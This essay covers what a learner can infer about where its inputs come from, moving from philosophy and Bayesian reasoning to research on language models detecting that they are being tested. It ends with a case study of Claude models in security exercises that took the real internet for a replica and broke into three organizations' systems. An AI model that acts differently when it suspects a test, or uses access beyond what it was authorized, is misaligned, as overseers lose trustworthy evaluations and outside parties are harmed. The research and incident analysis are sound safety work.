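# What an AI can infer about its substrate from the regularities of its inputs

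## Reasoning from inputs to what produced them

A learner is any system that forms expectations or beliefs from inputs, such as a neural network, a program or a person. Its inputs depict something, but they also contain regularities left by the equipment or program that produced them. A digital photograph of a face, for example, also contains the noise pattern of the camera's sensor. People in several unrelated fields have used these regularities, called traces, to work out where inputs came from. Forensic analysts match pixel noise to a camera. Programmers have identified a processor by its rounding errors, physicists have searched cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, and some language models now infer from the look of a task that somebody is testing them. Each of these inferences goes from inputs to their origin, and some go further, to a substrate, which is the physical hardware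 and software on which the learner, or the world it observes, runs.

The soundness of such an inference depends on what exactly it concludes, and discussions of the subject often run three conclusions together.

### Digital, simulated, hosted

According to the digital hypothesis, the observed world is ultimately made of discrete units, so space and time have a smallest step. According to the simulation hypothesis, somebody built a computation that generates the observed world. According to the hosting hypothesis, a host (a machine or an operator) runs the learner and controls its inputs, possibly as a test. This last hypothesis is about the learner's situation, not the nature of the world.

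*Against digital ontology* (Floridi, 2009) separates four theses that defenders of a digital universe tend to hold together: nature is discrete, discrete values can model it adequately, an algorithm can compute its evolution, and its laws are deterministic. None of these implies another. The physicist John Wheeler held that every physical thing derives from answers to yes-or-no questions, but he did not explicitly commit to a universe that computes. Seth Lloyd describes the universe as a quantum computer, which Floridi reads as allowing it to be partly continuous. A model also does not have to share the nature of its object, since, as Floridi points out, a computer simulation of flowing air is neither windy nor wet.

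*The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2003) analyzes the hypothesis that one has always lived in a computed world like the one machines feed to human brains in the film *The Matrix*. It divides the hypothesis into three claims: computation underlies physical processes, beings outside physical space-time created the physical world, and the thinker's own mind sits outside that world while exchanging inputs and outputs with it. A further clause adds that the creators designed the computation as a simulation. A theist may accept the claim about creation and reject the one about computation. Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have proposed that the universe computes, which does not by itself imply a creator. So a physicist who found a smallest length would have evidence for a grainy world but would need a separate argument for a programmer.

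The hosting hypothesis is true of most software. A bank's fraud filter may run on rented machines whose owner could give it any input, yet it reads real payments. Having a host therefore doesn't show whether a program is being tested, and even a test may use real data. Mistakes about this have practical consequences. In 2026, Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, mistook the real internet for a replica.

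### The learner's substrate and the source of its inputs

What a learner runs on is also a separate question from where its inputs come from. In the brain-in-a-vat story that Chalmers begins from, the thinker is living tissue and a computer simulates its world. The controller of a robot vacuum cleaner is the opposite case, since it runs on silicon but its inputs come from a real carpet. Agent Smith in *The Matrix* is a program in a computed world, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Why Make a Matrix?* considers simulations of this kind, which create the inhabitants along with their surroundings. Chalmers illustrates the separation with Descartes' picture of an immaterial mind. An angel who inspected the mind of a person walking outdoors would find no sunlight falling on it, but would be wrong to infer that the person is mistaken about being in the sun.

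Inputs are most directly evidence about the channel, which is everything between a source and the learner that shapes what arrives, such as a lens, a file format or a network connection. A photograph with faint seams every eight pixels has probably passed through JPEG compression, which processes images in blocks of that size. An analyst has to allow for the compression to learn about the camera, and for both to learn about the scene. The picture gives no evidence about the viewer's retina, or about the viewer's processor if the viewer is a program. To infer anything about its own hardware, a learner needs another premise, such as that the hardware helped produce the inputs, as it does when a program times its own arithmetic.

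In Floridi's main thought experiment, reality is either digital or analogue, and an interface stands between it and an observer. If reality is digital, the interface passes it through a digital-to-analogue converter, so the observer meets a continuous world in both cases and cannot establish which kind lies behind it. Floridi then draws the stronger conclusion that digital and analogue are features of how an observer describes a system, not of the system itself. Berto and Tagliabue (2014), in *The world is either digital or analogue*, reject that conclusion and also find a gap in the thought experiment. A digital world has nowhere to store continuous information, so the converter's output could only seem continuous, and the observer might discover this. The objection seems right for an observer of unlimited precision, but an actual learner reads its inputs to a limited number of digits, and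 a converter can still hide the difference beyond that limit.

A language model is in the reverse position, since its channel makes everything discrete. Before text reaches the model, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a whole number from a fixed list. Descriptions of rivers and lists of chess moves both arrive as whole numbers. The model would be correct to conclude that something upstream of it cuts text into pieces, but if it concluded that rivers or space come in pieces, it would be attributing a property of the tokenizer to the world. The numbers carry no information about the model's hardware either, because a graphics processor and a person with a pencil could work through the same ones.

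The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted by Floridi, made a related complaint about Wolfram's picture of the universe as an automaton. He said that a carpenter looking at the moon might likewise suppose it is made of wood. Berto and Tagliabue observe that even when a discrete theory of physics succeeds, concluding that the world is discrete is at most an inference to the best explanation. For the discreteness of tokens, we already have a better explanation than a discrete world.

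A language model can also state that it runs on graphics processors in a data centre without having inferred this. Its training text contains many such statements, and the operator's prompt, the instructions that precede a user's question, may name the model and its maker. These statements are testimony, and their reliability depends on who wrote them and why. An operator running a test, for example, has an obvious reason to write that the setting is real. Because a model can repeat testimony, a correct answer about its own origin is not evidence that it inferred the answer. To establish inference, an experimenter would have to show that the answer changes with the regularities in the inputs while the testimony stays fixed. Mixed cases are probably common. A model may have read that tests tend to involve implausibly tidy companies, and then encounter one. It would observe the tidiness itself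 but rely on testimony to interpret it as a sign of a test.

### Odds, and evidence that comes in clusters

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should shift belief between two rivals. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the observation, and the prior odds are the ratio of two hypotheses' priors. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

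Suppose a learner starts at even odds that the service it is querying is simulated rather than real, and that a fast reply occurs in 40% of simulated settings and 20% of real ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2, so one fast reply brings the odds to 2 to 1 for simulation, a probability of about 67%. This shift is modest, and the result depends heavily on the starting odds. A learner that started at 1 to 1,000 would now be at 1 to 500.

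The combined strength of ten such cues depends on whether they are independent, meaning that under either hypothesis the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the others. If they are, their 2-to-1 ratios multiply, and even prior odds become 1,024 to 1. But suppose the cues are ten fast replies that all have the same cause, such as a server in the next room. The server is nearby in 40% of simulated settings and 20% of real ones, and every reply is fast if it is nearby and slow if it isn't. Ten fast replies then have a probability of 40% in a simulation and 20% in reality, so the odds are still only 2 to 1. After the first fast reply, the other nine are certain under both hypotheses and so add no evidence.

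Actual cues mostly fall between these extremes, and they can be much closer to the second than a long list of them suggests. Suppose each reply is fast 90% of the time if the server is nearby and 10% of the time if it is distant. For the overall rates of fast replies to stay at 40% in simulated settings and 20% in real ones, the server must be nearby in 37.5% of simulated settings and 12.5% of real ones. Ten fast replies in a row make it almost certain that the server is nearby, which puts the odds for simulation at about 3 to 1. More replies cannot raise the odds further, because replies are evidence about simulation only through what they show about the server's location.

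An observation that both hypotheses predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds between them. For example, a language model receives tokens as whole numbers whether the world is discrete or continuous. A perfect simulation would deliver exactly the inputs a physical world would have delivered, so every likelihood ratio would be 1 and no amount of observation would change the odds. Chalmers (2024), in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, holds that we cannot know we are not in a simulation. Shifting the odds in such a case requires an argument about the prior, which is roughly what Bostrom's simulation argument attempts to give by counting simulated observers.

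### Underdetermination

When evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well, philosophers of science call the situation underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spent 10 dollars on apples at 1 dollar each and oranges at 2 dollars each. The total rules out six oranges but is consistent with one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on.

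The physicist Pierre Duhem traced one form of the problem to auxiliary assumptions, the beliefs about instruments and surroundings needed to derive a prediction from a theory. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one assumption is wrong, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* compares two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Leverrier and Adams kept the theory but dropped the assumption that there was no further planet. They predicted Neptune, which Galle then observed. In 1859 Leverrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory, which general relativity replaced.

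A learner whose clock readings are uneven may be in a simulation, but the clock may also be faulty, or the network may have delayed the readings. Most of the auxiliary assumptions it could revise are about the channel that carries its inputs. Duhem did not think every such revision was reasonable. After Foucault found that light travels faster in air than in water, Jean Biot could have kept modifying the theory that light is a stream of particles, but he gave it up. Duhem attributed this decision to good sense, which he admitted was vague.

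W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all belief. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) then formulated the thesis that every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it, agrees with it on everything observable, and is not just a rewording of it. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, notes that Quine considered it an open question whether the thesis is true.

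It is easy to invent rival theories of a sort. In one example, which Tulodziecki takes from André Kukla, beings create an exact copy of our universe that depends on a machine they occasionally switch off for maintenance. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that such rivals only bring back Descartes' evil demon. They threaten the belief that there is milk in the fridge as much as the belief in electrons, so they raise no special difficulty for any particular theory. Tulodziecki argues that a method guaranteed to supply a rival for every theory supplies rivals that threaten all knowledge alike, while a rival that troubles one specific scientific claim has to come from work on that claim, and there may not be one.

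Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied to the thesis in 1991 that theories are equivalent only relative to a state of science. New instruments enlarge what counts as observable, and the auxiliary assumptions that connect a theory to observation also change, so later observations may distinguish two theories that now agree on everything observable. This is surely right for imperfect simulations. A program that reads only text may be unable to tell a replica from the original, while one that can measure delays may detect the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of underdetermination answer that the rival theory need not be the same one each time, as long as there is always one.

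Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with identical observable consequences can differ in how well evidence supports them. On their account, Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid, is not a consequence of atomic theory but supported it through statistical mechanics, the larger programme. Samir Okasha has objected that the argument needs principles of confirmation that conflict with one another. The general complaint behind the argument has held up better. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, argued that defenders of underdetermination treat what logic permits as if it were reasonable to believe. Logic always permits a person to explain away an observation as a hallucination, for example, but that is a poor reason to do so. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, dismisses the general thesis as speculation that rests on too thin an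 account of induction.

Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argues that the danger comes from serious alternatives nobody has thought of yet. From Aristotle through Descartes to Newton and beyond, the evidence for the accepted theory of motion also supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that we are probably in the same position now, but grants that the historical evidence for this is fallible.

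For a learner trying to work out where its inputs come from, hypotheses it hasn't thought of are probably a more pressing worry than hypotheses that predict exactly the same inputs. Bayes' rule in odds form compares only the hypotheses the learner has listed. Odds of 1,024 to 1 for a test over live use are little help if the inputs are a recording of live use, or a live task that somebody padded with test material, and the learner had considered neither.

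### When the inference is legitimate

A legitimate inference starts by stating rival hypotheses, each specific enough to predict something. Some of them should concern the channel that delivers the inputs. For example, "the operator is replaying recorded traffic" is a useful hypothesis because it predicts that old timestamps will turn up, while "the world is fake" is too vague to predict anything in particular.

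The inference also needs a likelihood ratio that is known, at least roughly, independently of the case in dispute. The best way to estimate it is to compare the unknown input with a reference sample of inputs whose origin is known. A forensic laboratory can take test pictures with the suspect's camera. The developers of a language model can collect transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and count how often a cue occurs in each. Without a reference sample, it may be possible to calculate the ratio from a well-understood mechanism. We have no reference sample of simulated and unsimulated universes, so a claim about the whole observed world has to rest on a calculation, which itself depends on guesses about the shortcuts a simulator would take.

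The learner must let evidence lower its confidence as well as raise it. In the example of the fast replies, a slow reply occurs in 60% of simulated settings and 80% of real ones, so it should lower the odds of simulation from even to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The learner expects 30% of replies to be fast and 70% slow. Weighted by those figures, the two possible shifts cancel, so the expected probability of simulation stays at 50%. A learner that counts fast replies in favour of simulation but explains slow ones as deception by the simulators violates this arithmetic, because it expects to become more confident whatever happens. Leverrier's Vulcan hypothesis was open to evidence against it. He proposed a planet of roughly the right size inside Mercury's orbit, astronomers looked for it, and they eventually abandoned the idea when none of the supposed sightings held up.

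## Language models that judge whether they are being tested

Companies test a language model before they release it and assume it will behave the same way with users. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. To measure this ability, researchers give a model the transcript of a session between an AI model and a user and ask whether the session was a test. They know where each transcript came from, so they can score the answers.

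Researchers usually measure this ability with AUROC. The model scores each transcript on how much it looks like a test, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking tests above real sessions gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model that gives every transcript a high score can still reach 1.0 if every test scores higher than every real session.

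In 2024 Laine, Chughtai, Betley and colleagues included a task of this kind, using short excerpts, in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a broad set of questions that test a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, built a dedicated benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and tested nine leading models on it. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a job over many steps. People reached 0.92 overall on the same benchmark, so the models of early 2025 were well above chance but behind humans.

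### Twelve judges and 746 transcripts

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and material. It used 413 transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use, the latter mostly chats and coding sessions from public sources. Twelve models served as judges. Each judge read a transcript and answered up to five either-or questions about it. Its score for the transcript was the fraction of answers that indicated a test.

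Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and put the same five to every other model. Li and colleagues kept four of these and added 16 more. For each judge, they used a fifth of the transcripts to search this pool of 20 for the combination that it performed best with. Compared with the fixed set, the tailored questions raised AUROC by as much as 0.08 for some judges and made no difference for others.

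The twelve judges scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. The newest judges date from the spring of 2026, and their successors probably do better still. The gap between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure progress since Needham and colleagues' study, because the transcripts and the questions both changed.

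A judge's answer could also depend heavily on the exact question. When asked whether the motive behind sessions from two benchmarks of realistic professional and programming work was to measure a model or to get a practical task done, GPT-5.4 almost never chose measurement. When asked whether the same sessions came from a benchmark or a production setting, it chose the benchmark about nine times in ten or more. These answers are compatible, since a benchmark can reuse a job that somebody once needed done. "This is a test" can therefore mean several different things, and a model can be right about where a task came from while being unsure what it is for.

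### Recognizing the writer

Public transcripts of real use come from whichever models the users had, and models' writing styles differ enough for classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. Style is therefore a possible confound. It may vary with whether a transcript comes from a test, so a judge that seems to be detecting tests might instead be responding to how the model in the transcript writes.

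Li and colleagues checked for this with a crossed design. Six models judged coding sessions by six models, with about 50 sessions for each of the 36 pairings of writer and judge. Every session came from real use, so the right answer was always the same. If some judges were more likely to rate any session as real, they would give low scores to all writers. If judges favoured their own family, the low scores would appear where writer and judge came from the same family. If the writing itself mattered, some writers would get low scores from every judge.

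The results fit the last pattern. Every judge rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least like tests, with average scores of 0.41 from Claude judges, 0.53 from GPT judges and 0.60 from Gemini judges. Across all judges, these sessions scored about 0.16 below the other writers' sessions. Judges scored sessions from their own model family about the same as those from other families, with averages of 0.50 and 0.52.

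An analysis of variance, which divides the spread in a set of scores among its possible causes, attributed 27.08% of the variance to the judge's identity, 11.25% to the writer's identity, and 3.21% to particular pairings of the two. The rest, about 58%, came from differences between individual sessions. If the judges had responded only to whether a session was a test, the writer's identity would have explained none of the variance.

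The people who choose Claude may bring it different jobs, though, so the apparent effect of the writer could come from the tasks. To separate style from task, Li and colleagues cut each session down to the user's first message, then either kept the original model's reply or had the judge write its own before scoring the exchange. With the original replies, the Opus 4.5 sessions again looked least like tests, at 0.57 against 0.68 to 0.72 for the other five models. Without them, the tasks users had given Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests, at 0.49 against 0.39 to 0.43. Opus 4.5's writing style had therefore more than offset the test-like appearance of its tasks. The writer accounted for only 2.8% of the variance in these single exchanges, and 1.0% without the original replies. It is reasonable, but still an extrapolation, to conclude that style is also the main cause in full sessions.

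Replacing the last messages of a conversation may not remove the original writer's style. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed in 2025 that testers take a real conversation, delete the last reply and let the model under study write a new one. That would work if the telltale prose were mainly in the last reply. Li and colleagues had judges replace the last one, three, five or nine messages and then score the conversations. The writer accounted for 11.3%, 10.2%, 8.4% and 9.9% of the variance respectively, compared with 11.25% when nothing was replaced. Presumably the earlier part of a long session still contains plenty of the original model's prose, and the new turns carry on from it.

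The 11.25% figure describes how scores vary among real sessions, not how much of evaluation awareness is recognition of style. The effect of style on AUROC depends on the makeup of the collection. If one model wrote all the tests and another wrote all the real sessions, a judge could score highly by telling the two writers apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, the mixture of writers instead added noise that lowered AUROC. When Li and colleagues compared the tests only with real sessions written by the judge's own model family, AUROC went up, and a statistical correction for the writer's style raised it by 0.03 to 0.07. The confound is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust model rankings and single figures than to doubt that the ability exists.

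### The task and its surroundings

A model can also recognize a test by its task or by its environment, meaning the users and tools the model deals with, which another model often simulates in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls these task-driven awareness and environment-driven awareness. Environment-driven awareness is an inference from traces of the host, while task-driven awareness is based on the kind of work the host has chosen to give the model.

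Souly and colleagues argue that the difference affects how informative a test is. A model that becomes suspicious because of the task would be equally suspicious if it met the same task in real use, so its behaviour in the test is still some evidence of how it would behave there. This holds only if such tasks arise in real use. As they acknowledge, many safety tests involve high-stakes situations that no model has yet been placed in, and a well-informed model could reasonably find them odd.

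To isolate the effect of the environment, they started with their own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A language model summarized the task in each session, and the researchers reran those tasks in a simulation of the same working environment. They then asked models to pick the simulated session out of a pair. Most models were right less than half the time, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the simulated sessions instead contained scenarios designed to reveal sabotage of safety research, every model judged them more test-like than real work. Since most models had failed to identify the simulation on ordinary tasks, they probably recognized these tests mostly by the task.

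The writer confound applies here too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real sessions, while each judge wrote the simulated sessions it judged. Part of the Opus model's 62% might therefore be a reaction to its own prose. The other judges' near-chance results are more convincing because authorship could have helped every judge except Sonnet 4.5. These near-chance results, however, come from programming work at one organization and from 2025 models.

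Models that can distinguish test transcripts from real ones when asked do not always mention the possibility of a test unprompted. In the sabotage scenarios, the Opus model mentioned it in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned in writing first, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Without written reasoning, the rates were 12.7% for Opus and 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet Opus was slightly better at recognizing these scenarios when asked, so how often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how well it can recognize one.

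### What a line through the activations shows

If a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, one remedy is to look inside. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in this space that corresponds to being under test. They reused the 16 pairs of short prompts from which Hua, Qin, Marks and colleagues had built such a direction in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). In each pair one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. With *a(x)* for the activations that a prompt *x* produces at a given layer, the direction and the score of a new prompt are:

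*v* = average over the 16 pairs of [*a*(real-user prompt) − *a*(evaluator prompt)]

score(*x*) = *a(x)* · *v* / |*v*|

A high score means the prompt is towards the real-user end. If one cut-off on this score puts most tests on one side and most real prompts on the other, the model separates them linearly. Heidari and colleagues tested this on six models whose internals are public, using real conversations from the WildChat collection and questions from MASK, a test of honesty. Every model had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer.

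This establishes that the activations contain information that correlates with the difference between the two collections. A random direction did not separate them as well. But WildChat and MASK differ in much besides their origin, so a direction that tracked subject matter could also separate them. Choosing the best of dozens of layers also makes the result look stronger, and at some layers, especially in the Olmo models, the direction ranked the collections in the wrong order. The result is more convincing because the direction came from statements about users and evaluators rather than from the two collections, so it had to generalise to a different kind of material.

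We would have more reason to call the separation a belief if it influenced what the model then wrote and did. Heidari and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, read 3,000 answers by each of the six models to the MASK questions and rate any sign of awareness from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The internal score barely predicted which answers were rated above 0. Its rank correlation with the ratings never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than that of a random direction. We can't tell from these correlations whether the models have suspicions that they don't express or the direction measures something other than suspicion.

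Heidari and colleagues got better evidence by intervening. In four of the models, they added the direction to the activations while the model was writing, and pushing towards the evaluator end raised the ratings by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. So the direction has some causal effect on talk of being tested. This doesn't show that the direction represents a belief about the present session, because a direction tied to the topic of evaluation would also produce such talk. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, had earlier steered models in a similar way while also tracking their performance on safety tasks, which comes closer to testing for a belief.

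*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that researchers can locate an internal representation, manipulate it and measure its effects without being able to say what distinction it encodes. Probes like this one use labels that people chose, so a successful probe does not show that the model divides its inputs the same way.

In the Olmo models, whose makers published several stages of their training, the distinction was already present after the initial training on text, before the models were taught to be assistants. It became clearer when the models learned from example answers, and hardly changed after that. This suggests that models learn much of what they need to make the distinction from ordinary text, which now includes a good deal about testing AI.

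A newer technique translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another's activations and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Using these descriptions, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to think it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, they checked the cases by other methods.

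### The figures for recent Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, includes a measure of evaluation awareness based on the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated behavioural test, and a judge rates the transcript from 1 to 10. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts received a 6 or more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures of 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

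The model may have recognized more than 43% of the tests, because a rating of 6 requires signs that awareness shaped a concrete choice. Awareness with no visible connection to the model's actions gets 5 at most. The transcripts are also all tests, so they don't show how well the model distinguishes tests from real sessions. That would require the same measurement on real sessions, where a high rate would point to general suspicion.

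cheema has two complaints: the card leaves the prevalence of awareness unclear, and it offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The second seems to me the more serious, but the wording of the measure makes it puzzling as well, since a judge that connects awareness to a choice ought to be able to record what the choice was.

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. In October 2025 it declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of extreme scenarios because the model had so often identified them as tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). In June 2026 it called evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized", and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Evaluation awareness was also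 the main concern of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

Experiments on how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour have given mixed results. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, told four models that a conversation was a scored safety test, and refusals of harmful requests rose by 13.8 percentage points on average. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line about a benchmark of agent behaviour to a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative and comes from a couple of days' work on one task.

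In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found no significant change in the results when they told agents only that they were being evaluated. Telling agents what the evaluation measured improved the results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. This may explain some of the disagreement, since the notes in the other two experiments also revealed something about the purpose of the test. Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested.

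In all three experiments, the models were told about the test. The results are evidence of what a model does with that information, but not of how often it would have worked out from the session alone that it was being tested.

### How good the inference is

Researchers have an advantage here over most attempts to infer an origin from inputs, because they have large numbers of both tests and real sessions and know which are which. The model inside a session has no such reference samples to consult and must rely on what it learned in training. It may have learned a regularity that held for the transcripts of one year and the writing style of one model. Such a regularity can fail as soon as users switch to another model, with no sign to the judging model that it has failed.

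The inference also has a meaningful prior, because somebody could count the share of sessions that are tests. AUROC ignores this share, but a model has to account for it when deciding what to believe. Suppose a judge flags 80% of tests and 20% of real sessions, a likelihood ratio of 4. If half of all sessions are tests, a flagged session has an 80% probability of being a test. If one session in a hundred is a test, the probability is only about 4%. Before a model's release, almost every session is a test, and the model would be right to assume so even without evidence from the transcript. The same transcript can therefore justify opposite conclusions before and after release, and a model that still assumes it is being tested once it is in real use will make mistakes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes of this kind,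 in which the model took real people for simulated ones.

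## Claude models that took the real internet for a replica

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that three Claude models had reached the real internet during security exercises and had mostly treated it as part of the exercise. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and find a piece of secret text, the flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that their environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines with a working connection. The models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

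On September 9, Anthropic published a longer analysis. It added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mistook outside machines for part of the exercise but never called them simulated. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

All these models were right that they were in a test, but they wrongly inferred that everything they could reach was part of it. A test can run on real systems, by design or by accident.

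Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic later questioned the model at various points in the transcript, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorization 75% of the time. In reruns, a registration record showing that the business was years old barely affected the model's behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%. The other two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model of similar ability, were wrong about where their inputs came from.

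### Certificates, fast replies and the date

The internal research model had the better chance of recognizing the real internet, because it stopped to check. Its practice target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the open internet while looking for the target. It then spent about 50,000 tokens, the length of a short book, reasoning about whether that internet was real.

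The model's best evidence came from security certificates. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file whose signature traces back to a certificate authority, which is an organization that computers trust to vouch for websites. Anyone can copy a certificate, but answering as its owner takes a secret key. To pass for the genuine site, the builder of a replica would need to steal a key or plant a false authority on the visitor's machine. The model checked for a false authority and found that the one its machine trusted matched the published fingerprint of the genuine one. It correctly took this as a sign of a real system.

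The model also counted as evidence of a simulation a reply that came back in 0.155 seconds, which it judged far too fast for a round trip through the relay that carried its traffic. But in that time a signal in optical fibre, travelling at about 200,000 kilometres a second, covers 31,000 kilometres, enough for four round trips to a server almost 4,000 kilometres away. Large internet services also keep servers near their users. Unless the model knew how long genuine replies took over the same connection, it could conclude very little from the speed. It also took the absence of a well-known public storage folder as a sign of simulation, although owners delete and rename such folders, and a model's knowledge of them is only as recent as its training text.

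The model also wondered whether it was in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" because the date appeared to be June 2026. A model's training text ends before anybody uses the model, so the correct date will always seem too late to a model that assumes the present is when its text ended. A real system would show this later date, and so would most replicas, since their builders have little reason to change it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

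Mythos 5 made the same mistake in its own session. According to the July account, it took the year 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. It also failed to recognize the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections and counted them as further evidence of staging. An authority that became prominent after a model's training text was collected would be unfamiliar to the model. In a later stress test, one model argued that the real internet was "in reality (2025)" and would therefore have certificates dated 2025.

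After the internal model concluded that it was inside a full replica of the internet, it interpreted new observations on that assumption. For example, when a service enforced its access rules properly, the model called the service a faithful copy. It also mistook machines near its old target for other competitors' practice targets.

### The same evidence, one item at a time

Anthropic then checked whether the evidence had been misleading or the model had mishandled it. Researchers showed each item the internal model had collected to a separate instance of the same model, without the rest of the session. These instances read 66% of the items as signs of a real system. The model had originally read 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the other 7%. Its original conclusion was not due to chance, since it arrived at "simulation" 75% of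 the time when Anthropic replayed the deliberation.

For Mythos 5 the gap was much wider. Fresh instances attributed 79% of the outputs in its session to real systems. Mythos 5 had clearly done so in only three cases, about 1%, and it retracted at least one of these in its next step. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and didn't say whether the remaining 27% were real. Those unclassified outputs don't explain the gap, because it counted fewer than 2% of the outputs it did classify as real. The contrast between the two models is partly due to the method, since the figures for the internal model cover only the stretch in which it was examining the question, and Mythos 5 hardly examined it.

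Some of the gap between fresh instances and the original session may also be legitimate. An instance that sees a single output doesn't know that the operator has described everything as simulated, so it should give a higher posterior probability that a real system produced the output than a model that has read the prompt. The prompt should have much less effect on the likelihood ratio. A genuine certificate is evidence for a real site whatever the operator has claimed, so even a strong prior that the site is simulated doesn't excuse Mythos 5 for treating genuine certificate authorities as signs of staging.

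One decisive observation can also outweigh twenty weak ones. If the internal model had found something that only a replica could produce, it could reasonably have concluded "simulation" even with two thirds of its items pointing the other way. Instead it had found a quick reply, a missing folder and similar oddities, which were weak evidence compared with certificates that would have been very hard to fake.

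### Rerunning the decisions with different evidence

What a model writes before it acts may not influence what it does. To test for influence, Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points, a procedure it calls resampling. If a model acts differently after an edit, the edited material influenced its action.

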